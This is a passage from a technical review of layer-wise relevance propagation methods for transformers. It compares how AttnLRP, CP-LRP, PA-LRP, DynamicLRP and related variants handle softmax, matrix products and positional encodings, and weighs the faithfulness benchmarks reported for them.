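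Their other objection is sounder. The rule uses derivatives at the actual logits, which can poorly predict the effect of larger changes. With keys of (40, 40) in the example, the weights are equal and the output is 2. AttnLRP gives the keys scores of −5 and 5, but setting either key to zero changes the output by only 1. If both keys grew equally, the scores would grow in magnitude, but the effect of setting one key to zero would stay at 1.

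The opposite happens when one logit dominates. With keys of (20, 0), the first token gets practically all the attention and the output is about 1. The softmax's derivatives almost vanish at this point, so AttnLRP gives the query and both keys scores of practically zero, even though setting the first key to zero would raise the output to 2. The constant has absorbed all the relevance sent to the attention weights, although the large logit determined those weights. The constant therefore includes the error of the linear approximation as well as the default of 1/N.

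Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule passes on nothing when one output is close to 1. In attention, the path through the values still carries half of the relevance. The final softmax of a classifier or language model has no second path, so a confident prediction would leave almost no relevance to propagate. They suggest softening that softmax by dividing its inputs by a number greater than 1, but they did not test this and started from the logit instead. Jantsch and colleagues also start from the logit, but note that explaining a single logit misses parts of the model that make a word more probable by lowering the logits of other words.

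The softmax rule's scores also depend on numbers that have no effect on the model's output. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the attention weights unchanged. If a model adds a bias of −2 to both keys in the example, the logits become 0 and −2, but the weights and the output stay the same. The score of −0.210 moves from the first logit to the second, and the first key's score changes from −0.105 to zero. The softmax rule therefore violates implementation invariance. With frozen attention, the key bias doesn't change the scores.

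### What each side gives up

Freezing attention assigns no relevance to queries and keys, so the explanation can show which content the head moved but not why the head attended to it. A token that acts only by directing attention elsewhere, like the moneybag in the coin game, gets no relevance from the head. Achtibat and colleagues add that one can't use frozen attention to study the units that compute queries and keys, because their relevance is always zero.

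AttnLRP provides those scores but does not preserve completeness. A user can't interpret a token's score as its share of the logit, because AttnLRP assigns an unknown part of the logit to the constants. The user can estimate that part by subtracting the sum of the scores from the logit, as with biases, but the difference also includes every other conservation error in the network.

Both sides make exceptions to their positions. Ali and colleagues let the biases of linear layers absorb relevance, which their strict axiom would also rule out. Achtibat and colleagues recommend freezing attention in vision transformers when computing time matters, because the difference in faithfulness was minimal for those models. They also propose a version of the softmax rule for vision transformers that, like the z-plus rule, keeps only positive terms. In the example attention head, this version would give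 the first logit a score of +0.105, which again has the wrong sign.

### How much relevance the softmax rule loses

Several later papers describe AttnLRP's softmax rule as conservative. You et al., for example, write that AttnLRP's rules, including this one, conserve relevance locally. The worked head is a counterexample, because its softmax receives a relevance of 0.619 and passes on −0.210. The description holds only if the constant counts as a recipient of relevance, as when Bach et al. treat a bias as an extra neuron. Achtibat et al. take this view when they call the absorbed relevance preserved rather than lost. That relevance still never reaches the inputs, so the input scores are not complete.

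*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* contains a different version of the mistake. It restates AttnLRP's rules, leaves out the constant's share when passing relevance down, and concludes that this preserves conservation. But the formula still divides by the full output, including the constant, so the omitted share is lost. Conserving relevance would require removing the constant from the denominator too, which brings back the reversed signs. The error matters little for the paper's method, which compares the relevance of image, sound and text tokens with one another and does not need their scores to add up to the logit.

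*HiLRP*'s review of earlier work credits AttnLRP with preserving conservation through a transformer block. But in *HiLRP*'s own tests on image models, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for frozen attention. On one standard vision transformer, the softmax rule located objects better than frozen attention, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. *HiLRP* therefore freezes attention by default, despite its lower localization score.

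Jantsch and colleagues use the same linear approximation of the softmax for language models and correctly call it non-conservative. On 200 factual sentences, they found that the constants absorbed about 2.3% of the logit in each layer, with larger losses in the later layers, and described this as a small proportion. But Llama-3.1-8B, the model in their main experiments, has 32 layers, so losses of 2.3% per layer add up to about 74% of the logit.

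That agrees with their measurement at the inputs, where the normalized gap between the logit and the sum of the scores was 0.73. For gradient × input the gap was 1.01, about as expected for scores that sum to nearly zero after normalization.

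## The LRP variants for transformers compared

Ding and colleagues were the first to apply LRP to attention, in a 2017 study of machine translation. They used only LRP's standard rules, which double the relevance at every product of two computed matrices. In an appendix comparing the older variants, Achtibat and colleagues assume that Ding and colleagues passed relevance through the softmax with the identity rule, as they did for other nonlinear functions.

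Voita and colleagues' 2019 version of LRP carried scores back only as far as the attention heads, and their 2021 variant carried them to the input words. The 2021 variant expanded the softmax and the normalization layers around their actual inputs and spread the constant terms equally, which can make scores explode. It also used the z-plus rule on both factors of a matrix product, so the doubling remained.

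In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020, conference version 2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf removed the doubling by rescaling the scores after each product, but kept the identity rule for the softmax. In 2022, CP-LRP conserved relevance by treating the attention weights as constants. In 2024, AttnLRP propagated relevance to the queries and keys again, but the softmax absorbs some of it. Achtibat and colleagues left the two variants from 2021 out of their experiments because the scores were numerically unstable.

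*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) introduced positional-aware LRP (PA-LRP), which adds rules for positional encodings. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to individual tensor operations instead of whole layers.

| Variant | Softmax | Matrix products | Normalization | Activation function | Positional encoding | Do input scores sum to the output? |
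|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, 2017 | Identity rule | Basic rule on both factors | No rule | Identity rule | No rule | No, products double relevance |
| Voita, 2021 | Constant spread equally | Z-plus rule on both factors | Constant spread equally | Identity rule | No rule | No, products double relevance |
| Chefer, 2021 | Identity rule | Basic rule, then rescaling | Identity rule | Identity rule | No rule | No, the final map is not additive |
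| CP-LRP, 2022 | Frozen | Basic rule, values only | Scaling factor frozen | Ordinary derivative | No rule | Yes, apart from biases |
| AttnLRP, 2024 | Constant absorbs its part | Epsilon-rule, then uniform rule | Identity rule | Identity rule | No rule | No, softmax and biases absorb relevance |
| PA-LRP, 2025 | As AttnLRP | As AttnLRP | As AttnLRP | As AttnLRP | Receives its own share | No, it drops negative scores |
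| DynamicLRP, 2025 | User's choice | User's choice | One rule per operation | Identity rule | Handled like any sum or product | Depends on the rules chosen |

The "yes" for CP-LRP applies to networks with ReLU activations. In a network with GELU, the ordinary derivative adds an error at every activation. The identity rule would remove this error. Bakish and colleagues point out that a positional encoding added to the embeddings can also receive some of the relevance.

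### Chefer's rescaling

Transformers combine two computed arrays in the matrix products inside attention and in the additions at residual connections. Chefer and colleagues first score both arrays, u and v, with the basic rule. R is the total relevance of the operation's output, and S_u and S_v are the sums of these first scores over u and v.

"Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization" states in Lemma 1 that S_u + S_v = R for an addition, but not in general for a matrix product. Here S_u and S_v are the total relevance assigned to the inputs u and v, and R is the total relevance of the output. In an addition, each output uᵢ + vᵢ divides its relevance in proportion to uᵢ and vᵢ, so the total stays equal to R. In a matrix product, S_u and S_v each equal R, so the total doubles.

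Additions conserve relevance but can be unstable. If a residual connection adds 1,000 and −999, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues treat both problems with the same formula:

new R(uᵢ) = R(uᵢ) · |S_u|/(|S_u| + |S_v|) · R/S_u

The formula for v swaps the roles of the two arrays. Lemma 2 makes two claims about the new scores. The first is that they conserve relevance. Summing the formula over i turns R(uᵢ) into S_u, which cancels the last denominator and leaves

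new total of u = R · |S_u|/(|S_u| + |S_v|)

new total of v = R · |S_v|/(|S_u| + |S_v|)

and these add up to R. The second claim is that each total lies between 0 and R. This follows because both fractions lie between 0 and 1, provided that R is positive. Chefer and colleagues start the backward pass with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class instead of its logit, so the scores in every layer are shares of 1.

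For a matrix product, S_u = S_v = R, so Chefer's rescaling formula halves every score. Without stabilizers, AttnLRP's uniform rule gives the same scores, even though Chefer's rescaling does not come from a Taylor expansion.

At residual connections, however, the formula reverses every score in an array whose total is negative, because the factor |S_u|/S_u is the sign of S_u. In the example, 1,000 and −999 both become about 0.5, so the term that lowered the output by 999 gets half the credit for the output. The formula also conserves only the operation's total, because it rescales each array as a whole and ignores how much relevance each output neuron had.

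### Why Chefer's final map is not a decomposition

Chefer and colleagues do not carry these scores all the way to the input. They keep the relevance R_b of the attention weights in each block b and combine it with the gradient of the class score with respect to the same weights, ∇A_b:

M_b = average over heads of (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺

C = (I + M₁)(I + M₂) … (I + M_B)

The superscript plus sets negative entries to zero, and the identity matrix I represents the residual connection. The scores for the image patches or words come from the row of C for the classification token, which the model uses to produce its answer.

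The chain of matrices comes from attention rollout, an earlier method that multiplies the attention matrices of all blocks to trace how information moves between tokens. Rollout gives the same map for every class. Chefer and colleagues also used gradients, which depend on the class, so they could explain a cat and a dog in the same photograph separately. They aimed to do well on established benchmarks and avoided basing their method on a strict theory of attribution.

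The resulting map does not satisfy completeness. Suppose there are two blocks and a single token, so that each M is one number, and let both equal 0.5. The map is then 1.5 · 1.5 = 2.25. Doubling the weights of the model's last layer doubles the output and all the gradients, but the relevance still starts at 1. Each M becomes 1, so the map becomes 2 · 2 = 4. It would have doubled to 4.5 if its scores divided up the output, or stayed at 2.25 if they represented shares of it. Even if both M were zero, the identity matrices would give the map a score of 1.

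Multiplying relevance by the gradient can also turn evidence against a class into evidence for it. Under gradient × input, an attention weight of 0.1 with a derivative of −2 has a relevance of −0.2, and multiplying by the derivative again gives +0.4. Achtibat and colleagues therefore describe the result as an approximation of the mean squared relevance. Chefer's relevance scores are not identical to gradient × input, so the signs may not always reverse, but the map cannot show negative evidence in either case.

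Later in 2021, Chefer and colleagues published a simpler method that drops the LRP scores and weights attention by its gradient alone. Achtibat and colleagues report that this change improved faithfulness in cross-attention, where one sequence attends to another. If so, the relevance scores that LRP conserves contributed little to the final map.

### Relevance that ends in the positional encoding

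Many transformers add a positional vector P to each token's embedding E before the first block. The epsilon-rule divides relevance between the two in proportion to their values, as it does for any addition. If an entry of the embedding is 3 and the matching positional entry is 1, a relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 for the embedding and 0.5 for the position. An explanation that reports only the embedding's 1.5 omits the other 0.5. Bakish and colleagues prove this as Lemma 3.1 by doing the same subtraction for the whole input.

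Whether any relevance is lost depends on where the backward pass stops. If it stops at the sum E + P, the token receives the full relevance of 2 and the scores remain complete, but each score combines the relevance of the token's identity and its position.

Bakish and colleagues instead redefine the input as pairs of token and position. Token i has an embedding Eᵢ and a separate positional input Pᵢ,ₖ for every layer k that uses position. For a learned encoding added at the input, there is only one such layer, and the rule is

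R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ/(Pᵢ + Eᵢ + ε) · R(Pᵢ + Eᵢ)

applied entry by entry. The original transformer computes its positional vectors from sines and cosines instead of learning them. The same rule applies, because the finished vectors can serve as a fixed table and no relevance has to pass through a sine.

Bakish and colleagues found that positions accounted for 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance in the tiny, small and base versions of DeiT, an image transformer with learned position encodings.

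### Rotary encodings

Llama and many other language models use rotary encodings, which act on the queries and keys in every attention layer and add nothing to the embeddings. They group the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a rotated query and key then depends on the distance between the two tokens.

Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as the second factor of a product and apply AttnLRP's rule for matrix multiplication. Half of the relevance of each rotated query and key goes to the rotation:

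R(rotation at position i) = ½·R(rotated query i) + ½·R(rotated key i)

*HiLRP* classifies rotary encodings as linear maps because the rotation depends on the token's position and not on its content. A linear layer with fixed weights passes all its relevance to its input, so the older rules already conserve relevance at this step. Assigning half the relevance to the rotation is therefore not needed for conservation and reflects a choice about what should count as an input.

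In Lemma 3.2, Bakish and colleagues state that the new rules conserve relevance for encodings inside attention. Their proof relies on the underlying LRP rules conserving relevance too. This assumption fails because they build on AttnLRP, whose softmax absorbs relevance. The rotation step adds no error of its own as long as the rotation takes half the relevance and the query or key keeps exactly the other half. In the proof, they also treat the shares of queries, keys, values and rotations as equal. The shares differ if we apply the uniform rule step by step and let the softmax pass on all its relevance. The values then receive half, the rotations a quarter in total, and the queries and keys an eighth each.

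The last step then breaks completeness. To get one score per token, Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive scores, over the entries of the embedding and over the positional inputs of all layers. Scores of 5 and −3 therefore count as 5 instead of 2.

ALiBi is an encoding that shifts each attention logit in proportion to the distance i − j between two positions. Their rule for it divides the relevance of that distance between the positions as i/(i − j) and j/(i − j), but the second share should be negative. For positions 10 and 9, the printed shares are 10 and 9, which sum to 19 instead of 1. The corrected shares, 10 and −9, conserve relevance but grow with the position. At positions 1,000 and 999 they are 1,000 and −999, although the distance, and so the effect on attention, is the same.

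### An example with nothing but position

Bakish and colleagues also argue that ignoring positions makes LRP unfaithful. In their example, Lemma 3.3, an attention layer with ALiBi takes two tokens as input. Its query, key and value weights are zero, so the tokens' content has no effect, and every value vector equals a constant b. The attention scores depend only on the distance between the tokens, which gives an output of b for the second token and 0 for the first. Older LRP rules assign a score of zero to everything, because all the relevance goes to the bias or is multiplied by a weight of zero.

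The calculation leaves out the softmax, which makes the attention weights for each token sum to 1. Any weighted average of identical values b is b, so both outputs equal b whatever the positions are, and zero is the correct score for every input. Letting the values depend on the tokens could repair the example, but then the tokens would no longer have scores of zero. The example does show that LRP cannot assign relevance to position unless position is one of the inputs.

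### What positional scores add

Bakish and colleagues compared AttnLRP, positional scores alone, and the two combined in tests that add or remove tokens in order of relevance. The table gives the results of the test they call generation. The first number is the area under the activation curve (higher is better), and the second is the area under the curve of squared errors (lower is better).

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | PA-LRP |
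|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779; 7.63 | 0.771; 6.79 | 0.796; 6.52 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 0.803; 8.07 | 0.788; 3.92 | 0.806; 4.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365; 66.4 | 0.374; 61.0 | 0.377; 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token | 0.559; 41.7 | 0.557; 40.5 | 0.562; 40.5 |

PA-LRP improves on AttnLRP, but mostly by small amounts. Bakish and colleagues state that the error for TinyLlama fell by 51%, but that figure is for positions alone; the full method reduced it by 39%. They also write that PA-LRP beats AttnLRP on every measure for the film reviews, but in the pruning test on TinyLlama, PA-LRP's error was slightly higher, at 4.08 against 4.03.

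The rotary rule probably explains why positional scores alone can match AttnLRP. A token's positional score in each layer is half the relevance of its query and key, so it tracks how much the model used the vector at that position. In the upper layers, that vector already contains information from other tokens, so the score measures more than the effect of word order.

An ablation on Llama 2 also makes it hard to credit conservation for the gains. When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate positive sums for each layer, the activation score fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. This reduced version was worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. The step that helped most therefore breaks conservation, because it drops negative scores. Bakish and colleagues do not report AttnLRP with the same positive-only sum, which would separate the effect of dropping negative scores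 from the effect of adding positions.

On ImageNet photographs, PA-LRP did better when the test removed the least relevant patches first, with an average gain of 4 points across the three DeiT models. When the test removed the most relevant patches first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons. Its heatmaps overlapped somewhat more with the outlines of objects, rising from 50.1% to 51.4% for the base model and from 52.9% to 55.9% for the tiny one.

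### Running LRP as a modified gradient

Software rarely needs to carry out LRP's divisions. It can write the relevance of every number x in the network as

R(x) = x · G(x)

where G is a gradient with a few altered steps. The ratio that replaces the derivative of the SiLU works for any activation function, and the half rule becomes a halved gradient, as in MambaLRP. The table lists the change for each operation.

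| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | No change | No change |
| Activation function g(x) | No change | Ratio g(x)/x replaces the derivative |
| Attention weights times values | Freeze the attention weights | Halve both gradients |
| Softmax | Receives no relevance | No change |
| Queries times keys | Receives no relevance | Halve both gradients |
| Normalization | Freeze the scaling factor | Freeze the scaling factor |

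CP-LRP requires only adding detach calls, which don't change the model's predictions, and then computing ordinary gradient × input. *HiLRP* also multiplies activations by gradients at intermediate layers and records the total relevance there as a fraction of the logit, which shows where in the network the total stops matching the logit.

LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*) offers AttnLRP in two forms, a fast one for everyday use and a slow one that spells out the mathematical rules. According to Achtibat and colleagues, AttnLRP needs one backward pass and, with a common memory-saving technique, two forward passes. The technique recomputes some activations instead of storing them, so memory grows only with the square root of the number of layers. A leave-one-out test needs a forward pass for every token. According to LXT, LRP is patented and free only for personal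 and scientific use.

The modified gradient also works for other kinds of data. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to transformers trained to forecast, then adds up the relevance scores for each token.

### DynamicLRP: a rule for every operation

LXT attaches its rules to modules, such as an attention block, so each family of models needs its own patched copy. When Lee and Millan Arias wrote their paper, LXT supported Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. DynamicLRP instead applies its rules to the computation graph that PyTorch builds to calculate gradients. Each node in this graph is one basic operation, such as an addition or a matrix product, and Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 kinds of operation.

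The graph stores only what gradients need, and LRP sometimes needs more. The derivative of a + b with respect to either term is 1, so an addition node stores neither a nor b, but LRP must know both to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP solves this with placeholders called promises:

1. At a node with missing values, it creates a promise and moves on down the graph, recording each operation it passes.
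2. When it reaches a node that stores its own value, it replays the recorded operations forward to reconstruct the missing numbers.
3. It then divides the waiting relevance and sends the shares down the recorded path, without visiting any node a second time.

Residual connections can cause a deadlock. A node normally waits until it has received relevance from every node that uses it, but one of those nodes may itself be waiting for a value that lies further down the graph. DynamicLRP breaks the deadlock by letting a promise search ahead for the value before the relevance arrives.

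DynamicLRP's running time grows at the same rate as that of an ordinary backward pass, but its promises take extra memory. In a standard vision transformer, 224 of the 779 nodes needed a promise. DynamicLRP explained 9.7 images per second using 1.6 gigabytes of memory, while AttnLRP's own software explained 6.0 per second using 0.96 gigabytes.

Lee and Millan Arias checked the graphs of 15 models for images, text and sound, including Llama 3.2, the speech recognizer Whisper and the state-space model Mamba. Their rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 nodes, or 99.92%. Of the 25 uncovered nodes, 24 were a variant of the array-splitting operation, all in Mamba.

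A node counts as covered if a rule exists for it, even if that rule doesn't suit the node's role in the model. RMSNorm, for example, is missing from the list of operations, and models often compute it as a square, a mean, a reciprocal square root and a product. CP-LRP and AttnLRP freeze the scaling factor in that product, but a general rule for products treats it like any other factor. Recognizing the scaling factor would require the kind of knowledge about whole modules that DynamicLRP is meant to work without.

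The rule that Lee and Millan Arias describe for additions splits relevance among the terms according to their absolute values. Like Chefer's rescaling, it can therefore assign positive relevance to a term that lowered the output.

Users can replace the rules, and Lee and Millan Arias used different ones in different experiments. For the vision transformer, they skipped the softmax and sent all relevance through the values, as CP-LRP does. For the language model Flan-T5, they used AttnLRP's rules. They measured faithfulness, speed and memory, but not how close the sum of the input scores comes to the output.

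### Variants from 2026

*HiLRP* also breaks models into basic operations, but sorts them into four groups: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalizations and gates, and operations that only rearrange numbers. The last group needs no rule because ordinary gradients carry relevance through it exactly. Applying the method to a new model then only requires assigning each module to a group. The method is mainly intended for image models that merge neighbouring patches as they go deeper, for which earlier variants had no rules.

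*HiLRP*'s rules conserved relevance almost perfectly in a high-precision reference implementation, but on five trained models the pixel scores summed to only 0.77, 0.38, 0.35, 0.16 and 0.13 of the logit. *HiLRP* attributes the gap to the gamma-rule in the first convolutional layers. AttnLRP did worse, with totals of zero on four of the models. Still, if a user reads *HiLRP*'s scores as a division of the logit, more than half of it is unaccounted for on all but one model.

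*Playing the Network Backward* freezes attention and normalization as CP-LRP does, and adds a temperature τ to the alpha-beta rule. The extended rule raises each contribution to the power 1/τ before computing the shares. At τ = 1, which gives the ordinary rule, positive contributions of 3 and 1 receive shares of 75% and 25%. At τ = 0.5, they receive 90% and 10%. The shares sum to 1 at every temperature, so a user can sharpen or blur the heatmap without breaking conservation.

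*LIG* (2026) replaces LRP's rules with integrated gradients inside each layer. It moves the layer's inputs from a baseline to their actual values, scores each input token's effect on each output token, and divides each score by the total change in that output. Because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, the resulting shares sum to 1 for each output token, even when the layer contains softmax or normalization. This avoids both frozen attention and absorbed relevance, but every layer needs a baseline and an integral, and the shares become very large when the output barely changes.

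*Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) assigns relevance to the model's parameters as well as to layer inputs, to guide later fine-tuning. For a linear layer C = PW + B, the relevance of the inputs P, the weights W and the biases B sums to that of C. Conservation therefore holds only if the total includes the weights' relevance, which does not reach the input tokens.

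## Does conserving relevance make explanations more faithful?

Rescaling can make a set of attribution scores complete without revealing anything new about the model. If the scores sum to 2 and the output is 5, multiplying every score by 2.5 makes them complete but leaves the ranking of the inputs and the ratios between their scores unchanged. So if conservation makes explanations more faithful, it must do so through the way relevance is divided on the backward pass. Researchers have tested this with several measures, and the results depend partly on the measure.

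### How researchers measure faithfulness

Achtibat and colleagues use the area between two perturbation curves. They rank the N inputs by score and replace them one after another with a blank value, which for text is an embedding of zeros. Let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the input after k replacements. The area under one curve is the average output along the way:

A = (1/N) · Σₖ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), for k = 0, …, N − 1

They compute A for both orders of replacement and subtract:

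ΔA = A(least relevant first) − A(most relevant first)

A higher ΔA is better. In the earlier worked example, the network returns 5 for the full input, 7 without x₂ and 2 without x₁. Basic LRP ranks x₁ above x₂, so ΔA is (5 + 7)/2 − (5 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so the Shapley values of 5 and 0 also give 2.5, as would scores of 700 and 1.

Ali and colleagues use two curves. For the activation curve, they start with a sentence of only placeholder tokens, restore the real tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and average the probability of the correct class. This produces the same inputs as removing the least relevant tokens first, but in reverse order, so the activation curve covers one half of what ΔA measures. For the pruning curve, they remove tokens starting with the smallest absolute scores and average the squared error, (f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))². A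 good explanation has a large area under the activation curve and a small one under the pruning curve.

All these curves are measured on inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the results depend on the value that replaces the erased parts. When half a sentence is erased, the model's output may change for reasons unrelated to the erased words.

A third measure is the correlation between attribution scores and leave-one-out scores, calculated for each example and then averaged. It depends on the relative sizes of the scores as well as their order, but adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. Leave-one-out scores are also a poor standard when inputs are redundant. If either of two words is enough to make a review positive, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

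Overlap measures compare attribution scores with tokens that people have marked as the right evidence. One version checks whether the highest-scoring token is among the marked ones. Another, intersection over union, divides the number of tokens that are both marked and positively scored by the number that are marked, positively scored, or both. A method can do well on these measures by agreeing with people, even if the model relied on something else.

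None of these measures checks whether the scores sum to the output. Checking that requires comparing the sum with the output for many inputs, and only some studies report this comparison.

### Repairing gradient × input

The main early evidence that conservation improves faithfulness came from Ali and colleagues in 2022. They tested their two repairs to gradient × input, freezing the attention weights and the normalization factors, on nine datasets of film reviews, tweets, dialogue, molecules and handwritten digits. With both repairs, the method outperformed every alternative they tried in both tests on all nine datasets. The table shows results for four of the datasets, with the activation area first and the pruning error second.

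| Version | SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews | BACE molecules | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .664; 3.97 | .673; 2.16 | .624; 1.95 | .324; 69.82 |
| Gradient × input | .847; 2.10 | .920; 0.87 | .646; 2.06 | .942; 18.06 |
| Attention frozen | .855; 2.02 | .911; 0.77 | .645; 2.08 | .942; 18.03 |
| Normalization frozen | .907; 1.78 | .935; 0.69 | .702; 1.65 | .947; 17.55 |
| Both frozen | .908; 1.56 | .939; 0.65 | .707; 1.61 | .948; 17.49 |

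On SST-2, freezing the normalization factors accounts for nearly all of the gain in the activation test. Freezing attention as well adds only .001, although it helps more in the pruning test. On IMDB, freezing attention alone makes the activation score worse.

Normalization matters more, probably because standard LayerNorm processes each token's vector separately, so gradient × input loses almost all of each token's relevance at that step. This loss can change which tokens rank highest as well as the total relevance.

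The results on the digits are harder to reconcile with the idea that conservation produces the gains. In the scatter plots, gradient × input's totals were almost anticorrelated with the model's outputs until the repairs corrected them. Yet the repairs raised the activation area only from .942 to .948, while random scores got .324. Gradient × input therefore ranked the parts of the image almost as well when its totals were badly wrong.

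The repairs change both the total relevance and how it is divided among the inputs, so these experiments can't separate the two effects. They do show that checking where conservation fails is a useful way to find operations that need a better rule.

### A variant that loses relevance does better

AttnLRP lets the softmax absorb relevance, while CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance is lost at the softmax. The linear layers of Llama 2 have no biases, so CP-LRP's scores for this model should come very close to completeness. If completeness determined faithfulness, CP-LRP's explanations of Llama 2 should be more faithful than AttnLRP's.

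Achtibat and colleagues found the opposite. For Llama 2, they used 4,000 film reviews, which the model classified, and 4,000 samples from Wikipedia articles, for which it predicted the next word. For the vision transformer ViT-B-16, they used 3,200 ImageNet photographs. The table gives ΔA.

| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
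| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The standard errors for Wikipedia are about 0.13, so AttnLRP's lead of 3.08 over CP-LRP is not due to chance. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, the simpler 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues, also beat CP-LRP there, although it does not divide up the output. Integrated gradients did worse than both LRP variants, although it is complete by theorem, apart from the error of approximating the integral in 20 steps.

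These results show that completeness isn't necessary for a good score, but not that losing relevance helps. AttnLRP also sends relevance to queries, keys and gates, which CP-LRP leaves out. About half of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP on Llama 2 came from the gated feed-forward layers, where both variants conserve relevance at the product.

The image results support a similar conclusion without any change to attention. Replacing the epsilon-rule with the gamma-rule in CP-LRP raised ΔA from 2.53 to 6.06, and then switching to AttnLRP's attention rules added only 0.13. On a larger vision transformer, ViT-L-16, the same two steps raised ΔA from 4.96 to 6.97 and then to 7.17. The epsilon- and gamma-rules both conserve relevance when there are no biases or stabilizers, so the gamma-rule's extra weight on positive contributions mattered far more here than whether the softmax absorbed relevance.

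Lee and Millan Arias ran a related test with DynamicLRP, replacing parts of each image with a blurred copy. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP with CP-LRP's handling of attention tied with AttnLRP at 1.46. Integrated gradients scored 0.10 and gradient × input −0.003. AttnLRP scored 6.19 on the same kind of model in its own paper, which shows how much the score depends on the images, the blank value and the step size.

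On VGG16, an older convolutional image classifier, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit, an established LRP library, scored 1.69. DynamicLRP's lead came entirely from the test that removed the least relevant pixels first. When the test removed the most relevant pixels first, Zennit caused a slightly larger drop than DynamicLRP (2.72 against 2.65), and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, caused the largest (2.87). A single figure for the area between the curves does not show such reversals.

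### Leave-one-out scores on BERT

In 2025, You and colleagues compared the same two LRP variants on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, and concluded that CP-LRP was better. They used versions trained to classify film reviews from SST, a set of short sentences, and IMDB, a set of long reviews. They computed the leave-one-out scores by hiding one token at a time from the attention mechanism and recording the change in the predicted class's logit.

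| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, ΔA | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out scores much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but the two variants were practically equal on IMDB. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features, which would make it harder for any method to match the effect of removing a single token.

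Integrated gradients had no correlation with leave-one-out scores on either dataset, despite being complete relative to its baseline. On IMDB it also had a negative ΔA, so it ranked the text worse than chance. You et al. scaled each set of scores to sum to one, which may have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. Its scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), and when that total is negative, dividing by it reverses every sign.

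You et al. started with AttnLRP and switched to CP-LRP's treatment of attention in only some layers to find out where the softmax rule did the most harm.

| Layers with frozen attention | SST, correlation | SST, ΔA | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Layer 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| Layers 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
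| Layers 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| Layers 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| Layers 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| Layers 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, freezing attention in the upper six layers produced the best correlation, slightly higher than freezing all twelve. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule causes most of its error in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results only partly support this. The correlation there was highest when they froze the first seven to nine layers, and it fell when they froze only the last two.

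The curves disagree with the correlations. On SST, freezing layers 2 to 12 gave a ΔA of 0.98, and freezing the first layer as well lowered it to 0.79. If one layer can make that much difference, the gap of 0.04 between AttnLRP and CP-LRP on SST means little. On IMDB, CP-LRP had the better curves, although the study's introduction describes it as lagging behind AttnLRP on such measures.

### How both findings can be right

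Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful, while You and colleagues found CP-LRP closer to leave-one-out scores. These findings are compatible because agreement with leave-one-out scores doesn't guarantee good perturbation curves. When You and colleagues ranked tokens by the leave-one-out scores themselves in their BERT experiments, the curves were worse than for either LRP variant. On IMDB, ΔA was 3.14, less than half the value for either LRP variant.

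A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model recognizes three words and returns

f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2·x₃

where each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. With all three words present, the output is 1.2. Removing either x₁ or x₂ alone changes nothing, because the other is still there.

| Scores | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Correlation with leave-one-out | ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
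| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 |

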